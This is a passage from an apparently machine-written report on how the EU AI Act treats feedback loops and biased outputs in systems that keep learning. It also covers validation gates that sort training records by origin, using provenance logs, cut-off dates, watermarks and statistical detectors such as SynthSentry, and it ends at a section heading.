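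The rules on planned changes give providers a reason to accept this broader reading. Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A provider can hardly use this exemption for its quarterly retraining while denying that the system continues to learn. It could instead rely on the general definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23), which also excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, but the specific exemption is clearer.

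The most sensible dividing line is probably whether updates happen automatically. If a program retrains and replaces itself on a schedule, even only four times a year, it continues to learn. If engineers decide each time whether to retrain, on which data, and whether to release the result, the case for calling it continued learning is weaker. Courts have not had to decide this because the duty does not apply yet.

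An engineer who must approve every update is a kind of validation gate, so under this dividing line, adding a gate could take a system outside the sentence on feedback loops. The benefit to the provider would be limited, because other parts of the Act cover feedback loops in systems that have stopped learning.

### What makes an output biased

The Act does not define bias either (Meding, 2025, *It's complicated*). In the narrowest reading, bias means discrimination that EU law prohibits. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Such a criterion may be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate means. Neither type of discrimination requires intent.

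On this reading, a lender's model that learns to refuse beekeepers would probably not be biased. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights names characteristics such as sex, ethnic origin, disability and age, but not occupation. That could change if most beekeepers in the lender's region belonged to one ethnic minority, because refusing them might then be indirect discrimination.

Meding instead uses a definition from a 2021 Commission document, which describes bias as systematic and repeatable errors that "create unfair outcomes", for example by favouring an arbitrary group of users. Statisticians use the word even more broadly, for any systematic deviation from the true value. In that sense, a model that has lost the tails of its distribution is biased even if it treats nobody unfairly.

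The wording of the Act supports more than one of these readings. Article 10(2)(f), on training data, covers only biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. Article 15(4) has no such limit. Legislators may have wanted it to go further, or they may have seen no need to repeat the limit. Recital 67, which also mentions feedback loops, describes biases that gradually grow and amplify existing discrimination, as in the lending and policing examples.

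Even the limited list in Article 10 covers health and safety as well as discrimination. A diagnostic system that gradually stops recognising a rare disease would therefore have a relevant bias, whoever the patients are. A writing assistant whose style becomes monotonous would not have one, even as part of a high-risk system. Losing rare cases therefore seems to matter legally when those cases are people, or when missing them could hurt somebody. Because Article 15(4) refers to "possibly biased" outputs, a provider cannot wait for proof of bias before it acts.

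A provider must then decide how to measure bias. Meding notes that some of the usual fairness measures are mathematically incompatible, so developers can pick one that makes their system look fair. Suppose 60% of the men and 40% of the women who apply for a job are suitable by the employer's own criteria. A program that makes no errors recommends 60% of the men and 40% of the women. It passes a test that compares error rates between men and women but fails one that compares recommendation rates. Article 15(4) does not specify which test a provider should use.

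### "As far as possible"

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) uses the stricter phrase "as resilient as possible". Nolte, Rateike and Finck treat Article 15(1) as a general principle that Article 15(4) makes more specific. They conclude that, for robustness, "appropriate" means as resilient as possible, given the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

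A provider can therefore meet the duty on feedback loops even if some risk remains. Article 9, on risk management, allows a remaining risk if it "is judged to be acceptable", and calls for providers to balance the measures they take under different requirements. But what counts as acceptable can change. If researchers find a cheap and reliable way to correct a type of loop, a provider that ignores it will struggle to argue that it has reduced the risk as far as possible.

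The sentence on feedback loops does not mention cost, so it is harder to say how cost affects what a lender must do. Weighting existing records costs almost nothing, so a lender would find it hard to justify refusing where the method works. Random approvals are expensive and can harm borrowers, so a lender could reasonably argue that they are not "appropriate" and that it should first try data from other sources.

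The sentence also means that a provider that has reduced the risk of feedback loops at the design stage must still address any that remain. A recruitment provider might prevent part of the loop by hiding the program's ranking from some recruiters, so that their decisions provide independent labels. Where the ranking still influences the data, the provider has to address that influence by other means, such as weighting or regular bias tests.

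### Systems that have stopped learning

A system that never changes after release can still be part of a feedback loop. The bank in the interest-rate example could keep the same model for ten years while the model's predictions raised borrowers' actual risk of default. Nolte, Rateike and Finck argue that providers may need to address such loops under Article 15(1), because a change in the population can make a fixed model less accurate.

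Under that paragraph, a system must perform "consistently" throughout its "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither term. One option that the three authors mention is to measure the variance of accuracy or robustness over time. Variance ignores the order of the values, so it would miss a steady decline, which is a typical sign of a feedback loop. Suppose one system's accuracy over four quarters is 90%, 88%, 86% and 84%, while another's is 84%, 90%, 86% and 88%. The variance is the same, but only the first system is steadily getting worse.

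Average accuracy is also insufficient if the harm falls on a small group. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires providers to report accuracy both overall and for the specific groups on which the system is intended to be used. A lender's figures for these groups are useful only if they include outcomes for some people it would normally refuse.

### Duties on data, planned changes and monitoring

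Article 10(2)(f) covers some feedback loops that Article 15(4) does not. It requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 10(2)(g) requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. Both duties apply whether or not the system continues to learn. For example, if a start-up trains a new CV-ranking program on hiring records that a competitor's program influenced, and never retrains it, Article 10 applies but the sentence on feedback loops in Article 15(4) does not.

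Providers must also have practices covering the origin of their data. The data should be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 10 does not prohibit synthetic data, but a provider that trains on synthetic data must show that the data meets the same criteria as any other.

A provider may need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a feedback loop disadvantages an ethnic minority. Article 4a, added by the Digital Omnibus, allows providers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias if strictly necessary. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must also protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards.

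The rules on data and testing concentrate on the period before the first release. Article 17 requires written procedures for data management, but only for operations carried out before a system's release and for the purpose of releasing it. The definition of "testing data" likewise refers to confirming performance before release. These provisions don't clearly cover records that a deployed system collects for its next round of training. Other parts of Article 17 are more helpful because they require procedures for managing modifications and for tests before, during and after development, including how often the provider will carry them out.

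The provider's plan for future changes is therefore one of the most important documents for a system that keeps learning. Annex IV requires a detailed description of planned changes to the system and its performance, together with the technical solutions that will keep it compliant. The test reports must also cover these changes. Stating only that the model "will learn from user feedback" would probably be too vague. The provider of a recruitment system could instead specify that it will retrain the model every quarter, use only decisions that a recruiter has confirmed, add no new input variables and keep accuracy within a stated range. Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers about the planned changes in the instructions for use.

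If the retrained program started using applicants' postcodes, or its accuracy fell below the stated range, the change would fall outside the plan. It would then be a substantial modification if it affected compliance or altered the intended purpose. A drop in accuracy for older applicants could clearly affect compliance, while a faster response time probably would not.

After release, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check whether it still complies. Systems must be able to record events automatically, and the logs should help identify substantial modifications. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, generally at least six months. If a lender's borrowers take two years to repay, six months of logs would be too short to connect a decision with its outcome.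 Data protection law may limit how long the lender can keep logs, so the lender needs to plan retention before release.

In most cases, no outside body checks these arrangements in advance. Except for some biometric systems, providers of Annex III systems generally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Authorities can later ask a provider to demonstrate compliance. Under the adopted rules, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

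### Agents that learn in use

Suppose a recruitment agent writes in its memory that applicants from a certain agency rarely accept job offers. The next time it ranks applicants, it reads the note and places people from that agency lower, even though its parameters have not changed. Fewer of them get offers, so the agent has little chance to discover that the note was wrong.

The Act's definitions make this case difficult. The note fits the definition of "input data" well, since that is data a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. It is not "training data", which is used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Article 15(4) refers to outputs that influence "input for future operations", so the agent literally has a feedback loop, but it is unclear whether the agent also continues to learn. It is easier to argue that it does under Nannini and colleagues' reading of "adaptiveness",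 which includes the accumulation of memory, but Article 15(4) does not use the word "adaptiveness".

Planned changes are also harder to describe for an agent than for a program retrained every quarter, whose provider can describe each step in advance. An agent's provider does not know what the agent will write in its memory. After a few months, each customer's copy may behave differently, so testing one copy reveals little about the others. The provider could instead set limits, such as which facts the agent may store, how long it may keep them and when a person must review them. Authorities may or may not accept such limits as a sufficiently detailed description of the planned changes.

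Another company may also replace the language model the agent runs on. If the agent's provider did not plan for this, it has to determine whether the replacement is a substantial modification, possibly with little information about the new model.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) recognises that assessing agents may require separate expertise. It introduces a list of codes for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems. One code covers systems that "learn from their environment", and another covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI. The first explicitly excludes systems covered by the second, so an organisation authorised to assess learning systems is not automatically authorised to assess agents. The codes do not change what Article 15(4) requires.

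### General-purpose models trained on web data

Article 15(4) does not apply when a company trains its next language model on web pages generated by earlier models. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, while general-purpose AI models come under a separate chapter. A model trained from scratch is also a new product, so it is doubtful that an earlier one has "continued to learn". The sentence on feedback loops seems to concern a system's own outputs, but much of the AI text on the web comes from other companies' models. Finally, the main harm of such training is a loss of information, which is not always a bias.

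This changes when somebody builds a high-risk system on such a model. If a company uses a language model to rank job applicants, its recruitment system has to comply with Article 15, and the company is responsible even if it did not train the model. It can test the finished system for bias, but it usually cannot examine the model's training data. The model's provider has to tell companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limitations, which is much less than giving them access to the data.

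Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. They must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The template, published in July 2025, has a section on synthetic data. Providers must state there whether they used AI to generate training data for the model, or had others do so, and identify the models that produced it.

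The summary covers deliberate synthetic data better than accidental contamination. Readers may learn from it that a developer used its previous model to write textbooks. AI-written pages that a crawler collected belong in the section on web data, where the provider lists the main domains but does not have to estimate how much of the text a model wrote. Article 50 separately requires providers of generative systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it.

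Providers of general-purpose models must also keep more detailed documentation for the authorities, covering where their data came from and how they filtered it. Neither duty sets a maximum share of synthetic data or requires a test for model collapse. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### When the duty takes effect

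The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the reform entered into force on 27 July 2026. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

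The European Parliament and Council have moved machinery to the part of Annex I where sector-specific law applies instead of most of the AI Act. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. For the remaining regulated products, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply where the sector's own law offers at least equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so the duty on feedback loops could still change for some products.

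Article 15 will apply to systems already on the market before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This raises the question of whether retraining counts as a significant design change. If a bank puts a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027 and the system retrains itself every month, the bank could argue that its design stays the same even though its parameters change.

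Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This does not fully settle whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, because an older system has no initial conformity assessment in which the provider could have planned the changes. If retraining does not count, a private lender's old system could keep learning from its own decisions indefinitely without coming under Article 15(4). If it does count, the first automatic update after the deadline could bring the whole system under the Act. Excluding retraining fits the word "design" better, while including it fits the purpose of the rule on feedback loops.

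### Draft standards and guidelines

Technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into specific requirements. Companies don't have to follow them. But the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains that a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the Official Journal of the EU has published the standard's reference. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are developing these standards in a joint committee.

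Sources differ on which draft covers robustness because the organisations have divided the work differently over time. Older lists give prEN 18229-2 the title "Accuracy and robustness" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet that Luxembourg published in July 2026, lists the same number as "Transparency". The entry for that number in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, still has the old title, but its summary describes a transparency standard. Accuracy and robustness have since become separate parts, and DIN lists the robustness project as starting on 4 August 2026.

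| Standard | Subject | Status in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency, formerly accuracy and robustness | Draft |
| Planned EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August |
| Planned EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Under development |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published and applicable |

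CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for making the standards available. To speed up the work, the organisations asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The robustness standard, the most likely place for detailed rules on feedback loops, will almost certainly miss the 2026 target.

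EN 18286 is the only standard that has arrived. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system. Following it can help a provider organise its tests and records, but does not establish that a system deals adequately with feedback loops.

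The draft on bias could influence how authorities interpret Article 15(4). StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* summarises its scope as including bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their specification of the system. This could cover bias affecting beekeepers if a lender specified that occupation should not affect the result. The stated scope is not limited to this kind of bias, which would be a weak definition on its own because a provider that specified very little would have little unwanted bias to find.

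According to a June 2025 outline in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, the draft bias standard had sections on assessing bias in datasets and on reducing bias in both raw data and annotations. Reducing bias in annotations matters for recruitment and lending, where the applications are genuine but the system has often influenced the labels. The draft on datasets emphasised the independence of testing data. That would matter for recursive training, since a model tested on its own earlier labels may score well by repeating its mistakes. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the project entry for the datasets draft, also mentions ways to measure how representative and complete a dataset is.

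The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. In June, Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) discussed draft guidelines on a separate question, which systems count as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus requires guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, which would give providers of Annex III systems three months before their duties begin. The Omnibus sets no comparable deadline for the guidelines on Article 15.

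### Gates as a means of compliance

The Act does not mention validation gates, and it sets no numerical threshold or specific test for feedback loops. The closest requirement is in Article 9(8), under which providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit each system's purpose. Providers choose the metrics and thresholds, and must complete the tests before a system's first release. Article 9(8) does not explicitly require them to repeat the tests before releasing each retrained version.

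The argument for a validation gate combines Article 15(4) with the rules on planned changes. If a provider has to describe how a system will remain compliant while it learns, the simplest approach is to repeat the original tests on each new version and install only versions that pass. The provider could include this rule in its technical documentation, which would give authorities a definite rule to check. This is an interpretation of how the provisions work together, and a provider could choose other measures, such as collecting independent labels.

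The gates come from engineering, as in Akhtyamov's credit-screening simulation. Nolte, Rateike and Finck recommend that standards and Commission guidelines clarify how to measure consistent performance, and argue that providers should assess each component of a system as well as the whole, but they do not propose a gate. For a system that retrains, assessing each component would mean checking the data pipeline and the new model separately, since a model can pass its tests while the records collected for the next round of training are already distorted.

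A validation gate would not give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. If an authority asked for proof of compliance, the provider would have to explain why it chose its test and threshold, and show what it did when a version failed.

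## Sorting training records by origin

A provider building a validation gate can start by sorting records by origin. The gate uses any evidence about a record's origin to classify it as coming from a person, a known model or an unknown source. The provider then admits the record, excludes it, gives it less weight in training or labels it for later steps. A lender might admit repayment records, exclude its own model's estimates of what refused applicants would have repaid, and give half weight to files bought from a broker who cannot say how they were made. The rule for unknown sources matters most for records collected from the web.

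### Logging provenance when a system produces an output

The best time to record an output's origin is when the system produces it. A program that ranks job applicants could log the model version, the score, the recruiter's decision and whether the recruiter saw the score before deciding. When the provider retrains the program, it could use only decisions that recruiters made without seeing the score, or give the others less weight.

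There are no general error rates for such logs, because their accuracy depends on the software and the staff who fill them in. The logs' main weakness is mixed authorship. If a recruiter confirms 200 recommendations in an hour, the log lists the recruiter as the author of labels that really came from the program. The provider can estimate the program's influence by hiding its score in a random sample of cases. If recruiters agree with the program 95% of the time when they see the score and 75% when they don't, the score probably accounts for about 20 percentage points of the agreement.

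Agents need longer records because their outputs pass through more steps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes a "decision–action lineage", a chain of entries that runs from the source data through inference, decision and action to the feedback that becomes new data. Each stage has a minimum set of fields, and each handoff between agents gets its own entry. Such a record would show whether the recruitment agent's note about applicants from a certain agency came from a document or from the agent's own guess.

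A log helps only while the record stays connected to it. Once somebody copies a text to a website, a crawler collects the text without its log entry. A provider could keep a copy or a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the text) of everything its model writes and let others check texts against it. According to Mondaq, a draft of the EU code of practice on marking AI content suggested this for cases where other marks are unreliable. Digital Watch's *EU updates voluntary code for labelling AI-generated content* reports that the March 2026 draft made it optional. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if a single comma changes. A search for near matches tolerates small edits, but it also finds quotations and stock phrases and requires the provider to keep a record of what its customers generated.

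### Cut-off dates and protected stores of human data

A developer can also admit only material from before generative AI was common. The usual cut-off is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, compare data from before the cut-off to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments value for its low radioactivity.

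The rule works only if the dates are accurate. Burden and colleagues warn that people can easily change date stamps, and most web pages have no machine-readable date. An archive's own record of when it saved a page is much better evidence. Even with a reliable date, a few old pages contain machine translations or automatic weather reports. If the store is protected from changes, later edits cannot contaminate the saved copies, so paraphrasing doesn't defeat this gate.

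The drawback is that old data becomes increasingly outdated. A language model trained only on pages from before 2022 would have no information about later laws, medicines or slang. For a lender, the equivalent cut-off is the day its first scoring model went live. Loan files from before that day are free of the model's influence, but they describe borrowers under old interest rates and reflect any prejudices the loan officers had.

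### Watermarks, metadata and the duty to mark AI content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act has required providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Content from before August needs no mark, so more than three years of AI text will stay on the web unmarked.

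Article 50(2) is meant to help people recognise AI content, and it does not require developers to look for marks before they train on a text. It also covers few of the feedback loops that Article 15(4) addresses. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) excludes short sequences of numbers or letters, data labels, source code and systems that only rank existing content from the marking requirement. A credit score or a ranking of job applicants therefore needs no mark.

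Text watermarks are one widely used kind of mark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model often has several equally good options for the next word, such as "overcast" and "grey", and a random number normally determines which one it uses. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check how well the words match the key.

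As a simplified example, suppose ordinary text matches the key in half of the places where the model had a real choice, and watermarked text matches it in 70%. A watermarked passage with 200 such places has about 140 matches, which ordinary text would reach about once in 100 million passages. With only 50 places, it has about 35 matches, which ordinary text reaches about once in 300 passages. Editing has a similar effect to shortening. If it destroys the pattern in half of the 200 places, the expected number of matches falls to 120, which ordinary text reaches about once in 300 to 400 passages. That false alarm rate would be tolerable for checking one essay, but it would produce around three million false alarms in a billion web pages.

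Watermarks are therefore weak in short texts, and in code and factual passages, where the model has few free choices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code of practice, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the threshold was set at 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Many product reviews and forum comments are shorter than that.

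GeekWire noted that Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate in August 2026, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company did not address a question about such tests. Most evidence on editing comes from similar watermarking methods. Researchers could still detect those watermarks after a strong human paraphrase if the text was long enough, according to GeekWire. The watermarking researcher Jonas Geiping told Search Engine Journal that a paraphrase can remove a watermark, but that a long document needs more than a light edit. Translation does more damage, and Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* cites a 2024 study of three other methods in which it sometimes brought detection close to random guessing.

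Human writing can carry a mark too. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who has Claude clean up or translate a press release may get a marked document. Light proofreading leaves few of Claude's own word choices to detect, but in a translation Claude chooses every word. A gate that excludes everything with a mark will therefore discard an essay that somebody wrote in Portuguese and had Claude translate into English, but admit an essay that Claude wrote and that was then translated by a model that doesn't watermark its output.

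Many providers attach signed metadata to images and other files under an open standard called C2PA. A valid signature is strong evidence that the named provider's system processed the file. But Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots among the ways to lose the metadata. It also warns that some older Claude models may not reliably watermark text at non-default temperature settings, which developers often use to generate training data.

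A developer who wanted to filter a web archive would also need access to every provider's detector, and would have to run them all on every page, because each detector finds only its own provider's text. Anthropic currently offers its text detector to regulators, journalists, researchers and similar groups, and to some companies that need to check their own Claude outputs. That list does not include rival laboratories cleaning their training data. According to the law firm PLMJ, the final code of practice limits access to the less reliable methods, including watermark detection in free-form text, to specialists. For now, marks can help a developer exclude some known AI content, especially its own, but the lack of a mark is not evidence that a person wrote something.

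### Marks that a model may learn

Marking can also interfere with training. *Transparency as Architecture* (Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may learn the mark instead of the content. Suppose a hospital has few scans of a rare disease and generates 1,000 more, each with a watermark, while nearly all its scans of healthy patients are real. The watermark then predicts the disease almost perfectly. A model that relies on it will do well on the hospital's own data but miss the disease in real patients, whose scans have no watermark.

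A model is most likely to learn marks that survive ordinary processing, while fragile marks disappear when a developer crops or compresses the images. Schmitt and colleagues suggest offering two versions of a synthetic dataset, one with marks for people and one from which the developer can remove the marks before training. Maintaining two versions takes more work, and the second could circulate without its marks and contaminate somebody else's data.

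The conflict is probably narrower than the paper suggests. Schmitt and colleagues read Article 50(2) as requiring marks that both people and machines can recognise, and they found it unclear whether training data needed marking. The Commission's later guidelines require only machine-readable marks. They also exclude outputs that pass only between machines and never reach people, and intermediate outputs that stay inside a closed product-development process. Synthetic data that a company generates and uses internally may well fall under one of these exclusions, although the guidelines do not mention training data there. A published collection of synthetic images would be harder to exclude.

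The paper also reports no experiment that measures how often models learn such marks. The risk is plausible where the marks occur mainly with one label, as in the hospital example, and much smaller where every label has the same share of synthetic records. Developers can record the origin in a separate field that the gate reads but the model never receives as input. This avoids the problem for data they generate themselves, but not for images that already have a watermark in their pixels.

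### Statistical detectors

Detectors such as Open Pangram work from the text alone and need no mark or key. In the simplest gate, the developer excludes every record that scores above a threshold.

Suppose 30% of 1,000 documents are AI text, and a detector catches 90% of it while wrongly flagging 5% of human text. It misses 30 of the 300 AI documents and flags 35 of the 700 human ones. The accepted set contains 665 human and 30 AI documents, so AI text still makes up about 4.3% of it. The result depends on how much AI text there was to begin with:

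| AI share before filtering | AI share of accepted documents | Human share of discarded documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 33% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 11% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 5% |

A large part of what the gate discards is human writing when AI text is rare, and much of the AI text gets through when it is common. The detector would have to catch about 99.8% of AI text to reduce its share of the records from 30% to 0.1%, the level at which Dohmatob and colleagues found lasting harm in regression. Running the same detector twice would not help, because it would make the same mistakes again.

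Detectors also make more errors on unfamiliar text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained three detectors on documents from ten subject areas and 27 language models. The best one was 94.8% accurate on similar test documents, but only 86.1% accurate when the subject areas were new and the AI text came from GPT-4, which was not among the 27 models. The accuracy of the other two fell from about 95% to 81%. Each figure is the average of the accuracy on human text and the accuracy on AI text.

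### Detector scores as sampling weights

Because detectors make so many mistakes, Drayson and colleagues do not exclude anything outright. They draw the training set at random from the mixed pool and make passages that look human more likely to appear. If qᵢ is the detector's estimate that passage i is AI text, its chance of selection in each draw is

wᵢ = (1 − qᵢ)ᵇ / Σⱼ (1 − qⱼ)ᵇ

The exponent b corrects for the detector's tendency to label too much text as AI-written. A larger b favours human-looking text more strongly. With b = 2, a passage with a score of 0.1 is 81 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.9. The researchers draw 1.5 times as many passages as the pool contains and allow each to appear up to ten times.

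They tested this on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). In each of nine generations, the previous model continued passages from Wikipedia, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model again on a mixture of human and generated passages. With equal amounts of each, weighted sampling gave GPT-2 a final perplexity 4% to 26% lower than training on the whole pool, depending on how it generated text. For SmolLM2, the improvement was only 1.5% to 2.5%, and in two of its six settings the generated text scored more than 10% lower on MAUVE, a measure of how closely a collection of generated text matches human text.

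With equal amounts of human and generated text, the method did better than a hypothetical perfect detector that removed all the generated text. The researchers conclude that well-chosen synthetic text has value. But their method also trained on more passages, many of them repeated, which may explain part of the advantage. The study is good evidence that an imperfect detector can slow or prevent decline in small fine-tuned models. It does not establish how well the method works on text from current commercial models, which is harder to tell from human writing.

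### Screening a whole collection

Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, published in September 2026, score whole collections of documents, or sections of them called shards, because errors on individual documents partly average out. They use three features:

- Lexical diversity is the number of different words relative to the total, which tends to be lower in degraded AI text.
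- N-gram tail truncation measures how quickly the frequency of words and short phrases falls from the most common to the rarest. A steeper fall suggests that rare phrases are missing.
- Cross-model perplexity variance measures how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is. They tend to disagree less about AI text.

The method compares these features with a reference sample of text from before generative AI. If f is the list of the collection's three values, μ the average in the reference sample and Σ a table of how the features vary together there, the score is

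s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as large if the feature rarely varies that much in clean text and avoids double-counting features that usually move together. The developer picks an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and sets the threshold at the score that only 5% of clean samples exceed. The developer then removes the highest-scoring shards until the rest of the collection passes. Because the score measures distance in any direction, a collection with unusually varied language can fail as well as a repetitive one.

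The tests were very small. In one, Myakala and colleagues built 36 collections of 20 documents from a few handwritten sentences and repetitive templates. The combined score's rank correlation with the true share of contamination was 0.930, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Lexical diversity alone reached 0.969, so combining the features brought no benefit, although repetitive templates are easy to detect with a measure of diversity.

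They also tested real output from four small language models, with 12 human and 12 generated documents per model. When they excluded each tested model's family from the scoring panel, the probability of ranking a random generated document above a random human one was between 82% and 96%. Results varied so much between repetitions that the differences mean little.

When the researchers set the threshold from the same 15 documents they had used to fit the reference, it wrongly flagged 21% of encyclopaedic, legal and clinical documents instead of the intended 5%. Setting it from a separate 100 clean documents per subject area reduced false alarms to between 4.4% and 6.7%. But all the test documents except the source code came from templates, and real contracts and medical notes vary much more.

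A final experiment tested whether removing suspicious shards helps a model learn eight invented facts. The model learned all or nearly all of them from the contaminated collection, so filtering had little or no room to improve recall. Removing 75% of the shards also deleted documents that contained the facts, and recall fell from 100% to 75% in one case and from 88% to 63% in the other.

Myakala and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They did not compare SynthSentry with existing detectors, and none of their test data came from recursive training, so the results concern synthetic text in general. The method is also slow. On one processor core, without the usual optimisations, the three language models would need about 155 to 294 days to score a billion tokens. SynthSentry is a reasonable design for a gate, but these results are far too weak to justify relying on it.

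### Whose writing the gate discards

An overall false-positive rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups. Suppose non-native speakers wrote a tenth of the human documents, and a detector wrongly flags 32% of theirs and 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 5%, but the gate discards almost a third of the non-native speakers' writing.

A gate meant to prevent the loss of rare cases can remove some of them. Detectors rely partly on predictability, so they are especially likely to mistake human writing for AI output when it has a small vocabulary or a fixed format. Myakala and colleagues acknowledge that their false-positive study left out non-native speakers and plain-language material, such as texts for people with reading difficulties, and note that these groups are already underrepresented in training data. Watermark filters can also remove the work of people who used AI to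 translate or polish it.

If the provider of a high-risk recruitment system excludes cover letters that a detector flags, its training data may no longer meet Article 10's requirement to be sufficiently representative. Before setting a threshold, the provider can measure the detector's false positives for each group on letters of known origin. Giving flagged letters lower weights does less damage than excluding them, but a group whose letters all get low weights still loses influence over the model.

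### A legal right to uncontaminated human data

If detectors and marks can't reliably clean new data, old human data becomes more valuable, and companies that collected a lot of it before 2022 have an advantage. Burden and colleagues argue that newcomers may be unable to catch up by spending money. Email services, messaging platforms and photo stores hold large private collections that crawlers could not have copied. Established AI companies also get a continuing supply of human feedback from millions of users who rate answers.

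The paper expresses doubt that existing EU law solves this. Competition law can force a dominant company to share an essential resource, but the applicant has to prove dominance and abuse, and the cases take years. Germany introduced a specific provision on data access in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective. Article 10 of the AI Act sets quality requirements for developers' data but does not oblige anyone to supply it.

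Burden and colleagues propose that holders of large uncontaminated datasets be required to give access to anyone who can show a need for it, at a price based on reasonable costs. A trusted body, such as an international organisation, could hold the data and collect fees, which would be reduced or waived for research. For sensitive data, developers could use federated learning, which trains the model where the data are stored so that the data never leave. Burden and colleagues argue for acting early because contamination is hard to reverse.

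Privacy is the most serious objection to forced sharing. People who wrote emails in 2015 did not agree to let strangers train models on them, and federated learning does not remove this problem, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. Copyright and trade secrets give data holders further grounds to refuse. Forced sharing might also discourage companies from preserving old data.

The argument also depends on how harmful contamination is, which Burden and colleagues admit is uncertain. Experiments show much less damage when developers keep their original data. Newcomers can already download public web archives from before ChatGPT, so established companies' advantage is mainly their private data. The case for access seems strongest for scarce collections that contain little personal information, such as old technical manuals or digitised newspapers. For private messages, the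 benefit to competition would have to be very large to justify the intrusion.

### Origin and quality

A gate that admitted only human-written records would let in bad records and exclude good ones, even if it always identified the author correctly. People write spam, repeat rumours and make biased decisions. Such a gate would also have removed the rephrased web pages that helped models learn faster in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. In a lender's files, it would admit a loan officer's unfounded refusal of a beekeeper but exclude a debt ratio that a model had correctly extracted from the beekeeper's accounts.

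## Testing generated records before they are used for training

A provider can also judge records by their content, regardless of who or what wrote them. For synthetic data, the usual method is rejection sampling. A model generates more records than the provider needs, a verifier tests each one, and the provider keeps those that pass. The provider then compares the accepted set with the intended distribution and corrects any imbalance, because a verifier may reject some kinds of records more often than others.

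### What a verifier lets through

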